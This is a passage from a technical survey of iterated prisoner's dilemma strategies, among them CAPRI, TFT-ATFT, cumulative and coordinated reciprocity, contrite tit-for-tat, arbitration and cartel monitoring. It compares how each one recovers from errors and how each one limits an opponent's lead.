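CAPRI's faster recovery doesn't necessarily earn its users more. If either player makes another mistake in any of the three rounds after the first one, the record no longer fits the repair sequence, and both players defect until the next mistake. The same happens if both defect by mistake in the same round, a case that TFT-ATFT can repair. For a small error rate e, two CAPRI players average about 2 − 17e over an endless game, compared with about 2 − 12e for two TFT-ATFT players. Ordinary recoveries account for 4e of CAPRI's loss, and spells of mutual defection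 for the other 13e.

Which strategy earns more against a copy of itself therefore depends on the length of the game. Suppose players make a mistake once in a thousand moves. Two CAPRI players fall into mutual defection about once in 77,000 rounds and then stay there for about 500 rounds. In a game of a few thousand rounds, this probably won't happen, and they average about 1.996 each, compared with 1.992 for two TFT-ATFT players. In an endless game, the CAPRI players average less, at 1.983 compared with 1.988.

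The two strategies differ much more when they meet other opponents. The next table gives long-run payoffs when mistakes are very rare, with the user's payoff first. It uses the strict version of grim trigger, which never cooperates again after a defection.

| Opponent | CAPRI | TFT-ATFT | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same strategy | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| TFT | 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0, 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.33, 1.33 | 1.5, −0.5 |
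| Always cooperate | 3, −1 | 2.33, 1 | 3, −1 |
| Toss a coin every round | 1.25, 0.25 | 1, 1 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Always defect | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

CAPRI matches grim trigger exactly against win-stay lose-shift and "always cooperate". It comes close to grim trigger against the coin-tosser, with whom a CAPRI player cooperates in only a quarter of rounds. TFT-ATFT, which is mostly TFT, ties with every opponent here except "always cooperate".

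Murase and Baek found the same contrast when they drew opponents at random. Each opponent had 64 cooperation probabilities, one for each record, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The game was the donation game with benefit 3 and cost 1, with 1 added to every payoff. CAPRI finished ahead of most of these opponents, while most of TFT-ATFT's results were ties.

This is good evidence that CAPRI beats a wider range of opponents, but not that it would earn more in practice. An opponent with 64 random probabilities acts almost at random and hardly ever follows a repair sequence, so defecting is the best response. Against an opponent who reciprocates, CAPRI's strictness can lower its payoff. If a TFT player defects by accident, CAPRI's punishment provokes another defection, and both end up defecting until the CAPRI player cooperates by mistake. Each player averages 1, half a point less than when TFT-ATFT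 plays TFT.

#### Would a fourth round help?

Murase and Baek wrote in 2023 that there seemed to be few reasons to remember more than three rounds in a two-player game. As memory grows, friendly rivals become so rare that random changes to a strategy would practically never produce one. Remembering a fourth round also can't speed up recovery from a single mistake.

A third round might still help players cope with several mistakes, which cause most of CAPRI's losses in an endless game. Murase and Baek proved in 2018 that a defensible strategy must remember at least three rounds to correct two mistakes and at least four to correct three. CAPRI uses its third round to correct one mistake faster rather than to correct two.

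### Can Alice announce her strategy?

Murase and Baek argue that making a friendly rival strategy public is safe and even desirable. It is safe because defensibility, by definition, covers every strategy Bob could use, including one he designs after studying Alice's. If she announces generous TFT instead, Bob still can't earn more than he would by cooperating, but he knows he can get ahead of her by defecting.

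The argument for announcing a strategy is that Bob can then adopt it too and earn as much as possible. This matters because two friendly rivals with different strategies don't necessarily cooperate with each other. Suppose Alice uses CAPRI and Bob uses TFT-ATFT. If Alice defects by mistake, Bob punishes her once, she accepts it, and they return to cooperation. If Bob defects by mistake, TFT-ATFT requires him to defect again. Under CAPRI, this counts as refusing punishment, and both end up defecting until one of them cooperates by mistake. They spend a third of their time in mutual defection and average 1.33 each, although either would average 2 with a copy of their own strategy.

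Always cooperating doesn't help Bob either, since it earns him −1 per round against CAPRI. He has to know that Alice expects him to punish her mistakes. There are trillions of friendly rivals, so two players who picked one independently would be unlikely to pick the same one.

Bob also has to believe the announcement. If he does and adopts CAPRI himself, Alice has no reason to break her word, because two CAPRI players are in a Nash equilibrium when mistakes are rare. CAPRI also uses no randomness, so Bob can check each of her moves against the rules. An announced forgiveness rate of one in three would be much harder to check. He still can't tell a deliberate departure from a slip, but his response under the rules is the same for both.

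### Does Alice need to know the payoffs?

None of CAPRI's 64 moves depends on the payoffs. The efficiency test looks only at how often the players cooperate, and the defensibility test only counts who exploits whom. Both results hold for any payoffs. They make the strategy a friendly rival as long as three conditions are true:

- Mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection (R > P).
- It also pays more than taking turns to exploit each other (2R > T + S).
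- Exploiting the other player pays more than being exploited (T > S).

Murase and Baek point out that these conditions cover the snowdrift game and the stag hunt as well as the prisoner's dilemma. In the snowdrift game, T > R > S > P, so a player does better to cooperate with a defector than to defect too. In the stag hunt, R > T > P > S, so a player does best when both cooperate and worst when cooperating alone.

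Other partner strategies require more knowledge of the payoffs than CAPRI does. Suppose the benefit of cooperation in the donation game falls from 3 to 1.5, while the cost stays at 1. Mutual cooperation now pays 0.5, but a player who always defects averages 0.75 against win-stay lose-shift, so win-stay lose-shift is no longer a partner. Generous TFT remains a partner only if it forgives fewer than one in three defections, down from two in three. Players who use zero-determinant strategies have to calculate their cooperation probabilities from the payoffs, whereas a CAPRI player can use the same strategy in both games.

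Murase and Baek's claim is therefore correct, but Alice still needs to know that the three conditions hold. If taking turns gave a higher payoff than steady cooperation, CAPRI would still prevent Bob from getting ahead, but two players using it would miss the higher payoff.

### What the guarantees assume

Murase and Baek assume that later rounds count as much as earlier ones. If the continuation probability δ is below 1, CAPRI, like every partner strategy, is no longer exactly a rival. Without mistakes, however, Bob's total lead over Alice never exceeds 4 points, the same maximum as against a TFT player.

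CAPRI also remains a partner under the same condition as TFT. If both players start by cooperating and Alice makes no mistakes, she cooperates only if Bob cooperated in the round before. Bob loses 1 point by cooperating now and can gain 3 in the next round. He comes out ahead if 3δ is greater than 1, so δ has to be above 1/3. If the benefit were 1.5 points, δ would have to be above 2/3. Alice therefore needs to know something about the payoffs when the future is discounted, at least to judge whether the game is likely to last long enough.

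As with TFT-ATFT, the guarantees hold only as the probability of a mistake approaches zero, and the long-run averages depend on the game lasting long enough for a mistake to end a period of mutual defection.

Finally, both players must see every move correctly, including the mistaken ones. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* specifies this in its definition of an implementation error. CAPRI's two-round recovery works because Alice accepts punishment in the same round that Bob punishes her, so they must agree on who defected and when.

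## Can a running count of defections do the same job?

A player who tracks how many more times the other player has defected than they have can be both a partner and a rival, at least when later rounds count as much as earlier ones. The player has to remember only this number instead of a record of recent moves. But the number has to include both players' defections, and the players have to agree on it.

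### Cumulative reciprocity

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022) proposed such a strategy, called CURE, in *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity*. Under CURE, Alice keeps a count, d, of Bob's defections so far minus her own. She cooperates if d is no higher than her tolerance, Δ, and defects otherwise. If Bob also uses CURE, his count is −d, so he cooperates if −d is no higher than his own tolerance.

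Suppose both have a tolerance of 1 and have always cooperated, and then Bob defects by accident on two separate occasions.

| | First slip | Rounds between | Second slip | Next round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Count before the round** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Alice** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| **Bob** | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
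| **Payoffs (hers, his)** | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | 3, −1 | 2, 2 |

Alice overlooks Bob's first slip because it raises the count only to 1. His second raises it to 2, so she defects. Bob doesn't retaliate, since his own count shows that he has defected more often than she has. Because he cooperates while she defects, the count falls back to 1, and she stops defecting after one round.

The count then stays at 1, however long they cooperate. If Bob slipped a third time, even a thousand rounds later, Alice would retaliate again, so he can't earn extra leniency by cooperating. If Alice slipped instead, the count would return to 0.

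Players can recover from a mistake even with no tolerance (Δ = 0). Alice retaliates right after any slip by Bob, Bob accepts the retaliation, and both cooperate again, as quickly as they would under CAPRI's rules.

### Why Bob can't keep gaining

The count rises by 1 when Bob exploits Alice and falls by 1 when she exploits him. In the donation game with benefit 3 and cost 1, each of these steps is worth 4 points, so at any time,

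Bob's total lead = 4 × d.

Suppose Alice makes no mistakes. She cooperates only while d is at most Δ, so Bob can push the count to Δ + 1 but no further. She then defects until he cooperates, which lowers the count. His total lead therefore never exceeds 4(Δ + 1) points. With Δ = 1, the limit is 8 points, or 0.008 per round after 1,000 rounds. His average lead approaches zero as the game goes on. Bob never falls behind, because Alice defects only when the count is above Δ. Their long-run averages are therefore equal, as they are when Alice plays tit-for-tat (TFT).

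Two details in Li and colleagues' account need correcting. They write that Alice cooperates with a constant defector for Δ rounds, but under their rule she does so for Δ + 1, since she still cooperates when the count equals her tolerance. They also call CURE unbeatable in the terminology of Duersch and colleagues, but that standard limits the total lead to the largest gap from one round, 4 points here, and CURE meets it only when its tolerance is 0.

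Alice has to limit the difference between their total defections, not between their defection rates. If she tolerated a difference of one percentage point in the rates, Bob could exploit her in 1% of rounds forever and gain 0.04 per round on average. Strategies based on averages have a longer history, though. Akin (2016) reports in *Good Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Steven Smale introduced a class of them in 1980, in which players respond to the running average of both players' payoffs.

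#### What errors change

Once Alice makes mistakes, the count has no upper limit. Against a constant defector she defects too, but each sometimes cooperates by accident. Her accidents raise the count and his lower it, so it moves randomly up and down above her tolerance. With a 1% error rate and a tolerance of 1, a constant defector is about 50 points ahead on average after 10,000 rounds. His lead grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the lead per round approaches zero.

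Rossetti (2024), in *Mechanisms and Benefits of Reciprocal Relationships*, gives a proof that covers every opponent. If Bob's average stayed above Alice's, the count would eventually remain above her tolerance, and she would try to defect in every round. He can't defect more often than that, so he can't stay ahead on average. The proof assumes that both players slip equally often. A constant defector who never slipped would lead by 4e per round, just as he would against "always defect", and that lead also vanishes as errors become rare.

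### Does it meet both definitions?

Without errors, CURE meets both definitions exactly in the undiscounted game. Two players who use CURE always cooperate and earn 2 each. If Alice uses CURE, any other opponent earns the same average as she does, so CURE is a rival strategy. A rival strategy that cooperates with itself is also a partner.

CURE also passes both tests for play with errors, so it is a friendly rival. It is efficient because two users cooperate in nearly all rounds as errors become rare. It is defensible because, if Bob repeated a sequence of moves that gained him points, each repetition would raise the count until Alice stopped cooperating. Rossetti's thesis also contains a stronger result for the limit of rare errors. After any history, even one that neither player intended, neither can gain by departing from the strategy. Two users return to mutual cooperation from any count.

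At a fixed error rate, CURE has the same small flaw as other partners, which is that a player can gain slightly by switching away from it. With 1% errors and a tolerance of 1, two CURE players earn 1.973 each per round, but a player who always cooperates earns 1.980 against CURE. No opponent can earn more than that against CURE, so the gain from switching is at most 0.007 per round.

Discounting also causes a problem for CURE, which is not exactly a partner with any tolerance above 0 when δ is below 1. If Alice has a tolerance of 1, Bob can defect in the first round and cooperate from then on, and she never retaliates. At δ = 0.9 he scores 2.1 and she scores 1.7. With zero tolerance, CURE makes the same moves as TFT as long as nobody makes a mistake, so it remains a partner whenever δ is above 1/3.

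The next table shows what tolerance gains and costs. The second column assumes 1% errors and the last two assume none.

| Tolerance | Two users earn, each | Bob's largest total lead | His largest lead per round at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.961 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.973 | 8 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.976 | 12 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.977 | 16 | 1.38 |

Even with zero tolerance, two users earn more than the 1.89 that two TFT-ATFT players earn at this error rate. Raising the tolerance adds little, because two players who always tried to cooperate would earn only 1.98. A low tolerance looks better in a short game.

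#### Opponents who don't keep count

CURE does less well with some other cooperative strategies. Rossetti reports that when there are errors, a CURE player and a TFT player cooperate in only about half of all rounds, which gives each an average payoff of 1 in this donation game. The TFT player's accidental defections raise the count, and the TFT player never makes up for them. Once the count reaches Alice's tolerance, she responds to each move as TFT would, and the next error starts the usual alternating defections. Win-stay lose-shift does equally badly with CURE.

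CURE equalises payoffs with every opponent, so it also can't exploit an unconditional cooperator. It therefore lacks the third property Yi and colleagues required of TFT-ATFT, and players who always cooperate can spread among its users.

### Counting only one player's moves

CURE depends on counting both players' defections. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* describes simulations in which players respond only to the co-player's last few moves. Remembering more moves increased cooperation when players considered the order of those moves, but not when they only counted the cooperative ones. Such a count leaves out the player's own defections, so it can't show whether the co-player is retaliating for one of them.

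*Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) applies a one-sided count to people who keep changing partners. Each person's record is the number of times they have defected, and others tolerate up to K defections. If K is too high, someone with a good record can defect safely until their record approaches the limit. CURE's tolerance has the same drawback, but Bob can lower his count with Alice by cooperating while she defects.

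### Coordinated reciprocity

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*, count matching moves instead of defections. Their strategy, CORE, uses an index that starts at 0 and can rise to a threshold, θ*. Alice cooperates only when the index is at the threshold. After each round she updates it:

- If both players made the same move, it rises by 1, unless it is already at the threshold.
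- If their moves differed, it falls by 1, but not below 0.
- If their moves differed while it was at the threshold, it returns to 0.

Mutual defection counts as a match. With a threshold of 3, two CORE players defect together for three rounds and then start cooperating. If one of them makes a mistake, both indexes return to 0, and they defect for another three rounds before cooperating again. With a threshold of 1, CORE is win-stay lose-shift with a defection in the first round.

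A higher threshold gives more protection against a constant defector but makes mistakes more expensive. Bob can defect alongside Alice until her index reaches the threshold, exploit her once, and start again. He earns 3 points every θ* + 1 rounds. For a general benefit b and cost c, he averages b/(θ* + 1), which is no more than the reward for mutual cooperation, b − c, if

θ* ≥ c/(b − c).

Zhang and colleagues derive this condition for CORE to be a Nash equilibrium. When the threshold is strictly above this value, CORE is a partner in the limit of rare errors, because Bob loses more than he gains from every exploitation. In the game used here, any threshold of 1 or more is enough.

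However, CORE is not a rival at any threshold, because Bob gains 4 points on Alice in every cycle and can repeat the cycle forever. The second column below is for a 1% error rate, and the other two are for play without errors.

| CORE threshold | Two users earn, each | "Always defect" earns | Its lead per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.87 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
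| 10 | 1.65 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

#### How it fared against other strategies

Zhang and colleagues tested CORE in simulated populations, where players tend to copy strategies that earn more. They first let it compete with all 16 deterministic memory-one strategies, then with all 65,536 deterministic memory-two strategies. Neither set sustained much cooperation without CORE. Adding CORE with a threshold of at least 8 raised cooperation sharply, although it made up less than 0.002% of the strategies in the larger set.

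They explain this by saying that no memory-one or memory-two strategy could sustain cooperation in equilibrium at the payoffs they used. It is unclear which payoffs those were, because the benefit is 1.2 times the cost in the text but 2.0 times in a caption. They also overlook TFT-ATFT and the seven other memory-two friendly rivals, all of which are partners at either ratio when errors are rare. These eight were among the competitors, so being a friendly rival was not enough to prevail in this test.

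CORE also competed against 241 strategies from a public software library, including some trained by machine learning. Zhang and colleagues ran ten simulations for each setting, with a 1% error rate and thresholds of 5 and 10. They found that CORE consistently did better than the others when the benefit was at least 1.4 times the cost.

"Always defect" had the advantage over CORE when the threshold was 3 and the benefit was 1.5 times the cost. CURE also had a slight advantage over CORE when only the two of them competed. But players who always cooperate could replace CURE, and CORE could then exploit them and take over. When 50 versions of CORE competed, with thresholds from 1 to 50, a moderate threshold was the most common.

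These results measure how widely a strategy spreads, not whether its users outscore their opponents. CORE sustains cooperation but is not a rival, and it can spread while losing to every defector it meets because its users earn so much from one another.

### What each count costs

| | CURE | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| What Alice remembers | One whole number, with no upper limit | One whole number from 0 to θ* |
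| Cost at the start | Bob can exploit her Δ + 1 times | Two users defect together for θ* rounds |
| Later exploitation | None beyond that limit, apart from slips | Once every θ* + 1 rounds |

Neither count requires Alice to remember the order of past moves, but if she plays CURE, she must keep her count accurate for the whole game. Two CURE players don't need the same tolerance. Rossetti shows that their payoffs depend only on the sum of their tolerances, so tolerances of 1 and 3 give the same payoffs as two tolerances of 2. Two CORE players with different thresholds also cooperate at high rates.

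It is more serious if the players disagree about the count itself. Both models rule this out by assuming that everyone sees every move correctly. Suppose two CURE players have a tolerance of 1 each, and Alice's count is too high by some amount because she has misread or misremembered Bob's moves. This has the same effect as lowering her tolerance by that amount:

- If her count is too high by 1 or 2, they can still cooperate steadily.
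- If it is too high by 3, they take turns exploiting each other and average 1 each.
- If it is too high by 4 or more, they end up defecting almost all the time, because each believes that the other still owes a round of cooperation.

Ordinary slips don't correct the disagreement, since both players add the same moves to their different totals.

The indexes of two CORE players can also come to differ. With a threshold of 3, a difference of 1 leads the players to defect together for two rounds and then exploit each other in turn, for an average of 1/3 each. But each index has a minimum and a maximum, so a single well-timed slip can make the two equal again. For example, if the indexes are 0 and 1 and the players' moves differ, the second index falls to 0 while the first stays at 0.

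## What if intentions can be known, or moves are misread?

If players can tell which defections were justified, a strategy that remembers only the last round can be both a partner and a rival. If players misread moves, they remember different histories, and the same strategy remains a rival but stops being a partner. Economists have shown that cooperation can survive even when players can't see each other's moves clearly, but the strategies they use let an opponent get far ahead.

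In the easiest case, Alice can see what Bob intended, so she can copy his last intended move instead of his last actual one. Two players who do this never retaliate for a slip, so they average 1.98 each with a 1% error rate. If Bob defects on purpose, she responds as tit-for-tat (TFT) would. But players rarely have such direct evidence, and Bob has an incentive to call a deliberate defection an accident.

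### Contrite tit-for-tat

Contrite TFT doesn't require Alice to know Bob's intentions. She needs to know only whether his defection was a justified response to hers. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, trace the strategy to a 1986 book by the economist Robert Sugden. Each player has a standing, good or bad, which both players know:

- A player who cooperates is in good standing.
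- A player who defects stays in good standing only if provoked, meaning that this player was in good standing and the other was in bad standing.
- Any other defection puts a player in bad standing.

A contrite TFT player defects when provoked and cooperates otherwise. Suppose Alice and Bob both use this strategy, and Alice defects by accident.

| | Slip | Next round | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
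| **Bob** | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| **Standing afterwards (hers, his)** | Bad, good | Good, good | Good, good |
| **Payoffs (hers, his)** | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Bob keeps his good standing when he defects, so Alice has no reason to retaliate. Each player loses 2 points, as after a slip between two CAPRI players. Two contrite TFT players who slip with probability e average 2/(1 + 2e) each, or 1.96 when e is 0.01. The strategy is therefore efficient.

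Contrite TFT is also defensible, which makes it a friendly rival when both players see every move correctly. If Alice plays it without mistakes, she defects only when provoked, so she stays in good standing. Bob then has no excuse for defecting, and each defection puts him in bad standing until he cooperates. Alice therefore makes the same moves as a TFT player, and Bob can never get more than 4 points ahead. If an earlier slip has left her in bad standing, she regains good standing by cooperating once, so Bob can't exploit her contrition repeatedly.

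This doesn't contradict the proof that no memory-one strategy can be both, because players in that proof could remember only moves, while standing carries information from earlier rounds. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that no finite record of moves can fully replace standing. If two players have been taking turns to defect for a long time, only the one who started is at fault, and the record may not go back far enough to show who that was.

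Contrite TFT also avoids a small weakness of generous TFT and cumulative reciprocity (CURE), whose opponents can gain slightly by never retaliating. If a contrite player slips, she cooperates in the next round whatever Bob does. He earns 3 in that round if he punishes her and 2 if he doesn't, and punishing her doesn't lower his later payoffs. At a 1% error rate, a player who always cooperates earns 1.95 against contrite TFT, slightly less than contrite TFT players earn against each other. Sugden proved more generally that any departure from contrite TFT lowers a player's payoff against it, provided that slips are rare and another round is likely enough.

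Contrite TFT's advantage over unconditional cooperators shrinks to zero as errors become rarer, so it lacks the third property that Yi and colleagues required of TFT-ATFT. However, Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that contrite TFT restores cooperation more effectively than generous TFT when the other players have adapted to errors.

### When both players feel wronged

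After a perception error, unlike after a slip, the players disagree about what happened. Suppose two contrite TFT players are cooperating, and Alice mistakes one of Bob's cooperative moves for a defection.

| | Misreading | Next round | Next | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| **Bob** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| **In bad standing afterwards, according to Alice** | Bob | Nobody | Bob | Nobody |
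| **In bad standing afterwards, according to Bob** | Nobody | Alice | Nobody | Alice |
| **Payoffs (hers, his)** | 2, 2 | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 3, −1 |

Alice thinks she is punishing Bob for an unprovoked defection. Bob knows he cooperated, so he thinks her punishment is an unprovoked defection and punishes her in turn. Each believes the other keeps defecting without provocation, and their payoffs average 1 each until another error ends the pattern.

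Contrition doesn't help players who misread some moves but never slip. They always believe they are in good standing, so a contrite TFT player copies the move they think they saw, just as a TFT player would. Two such contrite players average 1 each in the long run, the same as two TFT players who slip.

Alice's strategy still works as a rival when she misreads some of Bob's moves. If she misreads a share ε of them, his lead is at most 4ε per round, or 0.04 when ε is 1%. Misreadings can make her retaliate without cause or overlook a defection, but they don't give Bob a way to exploit her repeatedly.

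Players can also disagree about standing even when they see the moves correctly. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) distinguishes perception errors from assessment errors, in which an observer sees the move correctly but misjudges it. It studies indirect reciprocity, where people respond to how others have treated third parties. Strict norms for judging reputations fail to sustain cooperation there too once observers disagree.

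### Does it help to forget?

One advantage of a strategy that remembers only a few rounds over standing is that a misread move soon drops out of memory. Yi and colleagues point out that two TFT-ATFT players disagree about the past for only two rounds after a misreading. They then share the same record again, and slips eventually bring them back to cooperation, whatever that record is.

Recovering from a misread move can take a long time, however. If Alice misreads a cooperative move as a defection, she retaliates. Her defection looks to her like an ordinary TFT response, so she doesn't notice a mistake or start the repair sequence. The players take turns defecting until one of them slips. At a 1% slip rate, they wait about 50 rounds and lose about 50 points each.

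Yi and colleagues therefore conclude that TFT-ATFT can cope with misreadings only if they are much rarer than slips. If players slip in 1% of moves and misread 0.1% of them, they spend about one round in eleven taking turns defecting. Making slips rarer doesn't help unless misreadings become rarer still, because slips end these runs of alternating defection.

CAPRI has a worse problem. After Alice misreads Bob's move and punishes him, he punishes her. Her record now shows Bob defecting, cooperating and defecting again, which is the trick she remembers a third round to detect. She defects, and both players soon defect in every round. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (2020), which extends CAPRI to groups, describes the same way back to cooperation. Once everyone is defecting, their records match again, and accidental cooperation can lead them to start cooperating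 again. With two players and a 1% slip rate, this also takes about 50 rounds, but each player loses about 100 points.

Win-stay lose-shift recovers much faster. If Alice misreads a cooperative move, she defects in the next round, and the players then recover as they do after a slip. Boerlijst and colleagues also propose a more cautious version called prudent Pavlov, which resumes cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. It can recover from slips and misreadings, but an opponent who always defects can exploit it every third round. Like win-stay lose-shift, it is a partner in this game but not a rival.

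### Asking a third party

Another solution is to restore agreement about standing. *Arbitration supports reciprocity when there are frequent perception errors* (Boyd and Mathew, 2021) adds an arbitrator to contrite TFT. In the model, a player sometimes defects while believing they have cooperated. The other player sees the defection and asks the arbitrator to judge it. The defector falls into bad standing if the arbitrator confirms the defection; otherwise, the player who complained does.

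Even a wrong verdict ends the dispute. Both players accept it, so the one in bad standing cooperates while the other defects, and then they cooperate again. But the arbitrator has to be right often enough to make complaining worthwhile. Suppose Bob defects without realising it, and the arbitrator is right with probability a. If Alice complains, she earns 3 in the next round if she wins and −1 if she loses. If she lets it go, she earns 2. She should complain if

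3a − (1 − a) > 2,

which means that a must be above 3/4. Tossing a coin would therefore not be good enough. When errors are very common, deterring deliberate defection also becomes a problem. Boyd and Mathew find that if half of all attempts to cooperate fail, an arbitrator who is right 90% of the time is accurate enough.

### Punishing when nobody has cheated

Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels, where firms agree to keep output low and prices high. Each firm can gain by secretly producing more. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, assume that firms can see the market price but not each other's output. The price also depends on random changes in demand, so a low price could mean that someone has cheated or just that demand was weak.

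The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all raise output to the level they would choose without a cartel. After a fixed number of periods, they return to the agreement. This is called imperfect public monitoring because the price is an unreliable signal, but every firm sees it. They therefore all know when to start and stop punishing.

In equilibrium, no firm ever cheats, so every firm can work out that weak demand caused a low price. They must still punish, because if a low price had no consequences, each firm would gain by producing more and the agreement would collapse. No firm gains by sitting out the punishment either, since high output is its best response when the others produce more.

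Suppose Alice and Bob play the donation game but can't see each other's moves or their own payoffs during play. After each round, they both see a signal, which has a 5% chance of being bad if they both cooperated and a 50% chance if one defected. They cooperate until a bad signal appears, defect for a fixed number of rounds whatever the signals show, and then start again.

| Rounds of punishment | Both follow the plan, each earns | A player who always defects earns |
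|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 0.50 |

One round of punishment is too little to deter cheating, but two are enough. With two, the players lose 0.18 points per round to false alarms. A longer punishment deters cheating more strongly than necessary and makes them lose more points.

Green and Porter give an example in which firms check prices weekly and each normal week has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm. Each alarm starts a ten-week price war, so the firms have about one price war a year and spend a fifth of their time in one. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s. In this model, such price wars hold the cartel together, though people had often taken them as evidence that a cartel was falling apart.

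The players can also choose which signals to punish. *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010) quotes an explanation by the economist David Pearce, who studied the best possible cartel agreements with Dilip Abreu and Ennio Stacchetti. If players punish more signals less severely, some of those signals will be poorer evidence of cheating, and the players generally lose more of their payoff to false alarms. It is usually better to punish only the most suspicious signals, but severely.

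People may not follow such plans closely. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* tested Green and Porter's theory in the laboratory and found that behaviour fit permanent price wars better than temporary ones.

### When each player has a private signal

Coordinating punishment is harder when players see different signals. Suppose Alice and Bob each misread 1% of the other's moves, independently, and plan to punish any defection. If Alice expects Bob to follow the plan, she will conclude that an apparent defection was a misreading. Bob probably saw her cooperate, so he isn't expecting to be punished and will treat her punishment as a new offence. She would therefore rather ignore the apparent defection, but if she always does so, Bob can defect without being punished.

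To decide what to do, Alice has to guess what Bob saw, what he thinks she saw, and so on, and these guesses become more complicated every round. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) studies strategies that avoid this problem. In a belief-free equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response whatever the other player has seen, so Alice would have no reason to change her plan even if she secretly learned Bob's private history.

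Generous TFT is a simple example if Alice forgives just often enough that Bob earns the same whatever he does, which makes her strategy an equaliser. With a 1% misreading rate and no discounting, she must forgive an apparent defection with probability 0.66. Bob is then willing to cooperate or defect after any history, and he doesn't need to know what she saw. If he uses the same strategy, she is indifferent too, and they average 1.99 each.

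Ely and Välimäki (1999), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that players using randomising strategies can reach any possible pair of payoffs that gives each at least what they could secure alone, if they are patient and their signals are accurate enough. Ely and colleagues found that in other games, belief-free strategies usually can't reach every such pair, even when signals are almost perfect.

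#### Why would an indifferent player cooperate?

The main objection is that indifferent players have no reason to follow the strategy. Boerlijst and colleagues made this point about equalisers. Two players who use them are in a Nash equilibrium, but either could switch to another strategy without losing anything.

Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, shows that this makes cooperation fragile in a population. Suppose everyone uses the generous strategy above and a few players start defecting in every round. Defectors earn 1.99 against generous players, the same as generous players earn against each other. But a generous player earns −0.66 against a defector, while another defector earns 0. Defectors therefore do better overall and spread. Heller proves that every belief-free equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma can be taken over this way, sometimes in two steps, except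 defecting in every round.

The strategy also has to match the exact continuation probability. If Bob cares slightly less about the next round, he strictly prefers to defect. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) considers strategies that remain in equilibrium at every sufficiently high continuation probability. With independent private signals, the only such equilibrium behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect in every round.

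These results don't rule out all cooperation under private monitoring. Heller notes that stable cooperation is possible if the players' signals are closely correlated, so that they usually make the same mistakes, or if the players can tell each other what they saw. Heller leaves open whether some new strategy could make cooperation stable without either condition, and suggests that the answer matters for competition law. If no such strategy exists, firms with independent signals may need to communicate to collude.

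### Who gets ahead?

Most of this work is about whether players can gain by changing strategy, not whether they can fall behind. Green and Porter, Ely and Välimäki, and Ely and colleagues prove results only about equilibrium. Heller's results and most of Boyd and Mathew's concern whether a strategy can resist invasion. That may be enough for a firm that cares only about its own profit, but a rival strategy must also limit the opponent's lead, which we can calculate from the rules.

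| Strategy | Errors or signals | Two users earn, each | Average lead of "always defect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrite TFT | 1% slips | 1.96 | 0.04 |
| Contrite TFT | 1% misreadings | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| TFT-ATFT | 1% slips, 0.1% misreadings | about 1.8 | about 0.08 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1% misreadings | 1.94 | 2.00 |
| Prudent Pavlov | 1% misreadings | about 1.9 | about 1.3 |
| TFT with a 90% accurate arbitrator | 1% unnoticed defections | 1.96 | about 0.7 |
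| Two rounds of punishment | The shared signal above | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| Belief-free generous TFT | 1% misreadings | 1.99 | 2.65 |

The cartel strategy can't be a rival because the signal doesn't show who cheated. Both players defect during the punishment, so the exploited player never closes the payoff gap. An arbitrator can identify the cheater, but each wrong verdict lets a constant defector exploit Alice again. Her opponent's lead disappears only if the arbitrator is never wrong. The belief-free strategy concedes the most because it keeps Bob's payoff the same however often he exploits her.

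*Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors* (2019) is one of the few studies to deal directly with relative payoffs when players misread moves. Without errors, TFT enforces one such relationship, equal payoffs. Misreadings, like slips, mean that Alice can no longer guarantee equal payoffs by playing TFT, but she still ties Bob's payoff closely to hers.

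## Can it work with more than two players?

A strategy can be both a partner and a rival in a group of any size, but players need longer memories as the group grows. They also risk very long spells of mutual defection if several mistakes coincide. TFT-ATFT already fails with three players, because every player now sees punishments aimed at someone else.

### The public-goods game

In a public-goods game, each of n players either contributes a token to a common pool or keeps it. The pool is multiplied by a factor ρ, which lies between 1 and n, and shared equally among all players. Each contribution benefits the group because ρ is more than 1, but the contributor gets back less than a the full value of their own token because ρ is less than n. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* mentions tax payments and cuts in greenhouse-gas emissions as examples. The game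 differs from those in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, where people belong to groups but still play in pairs.

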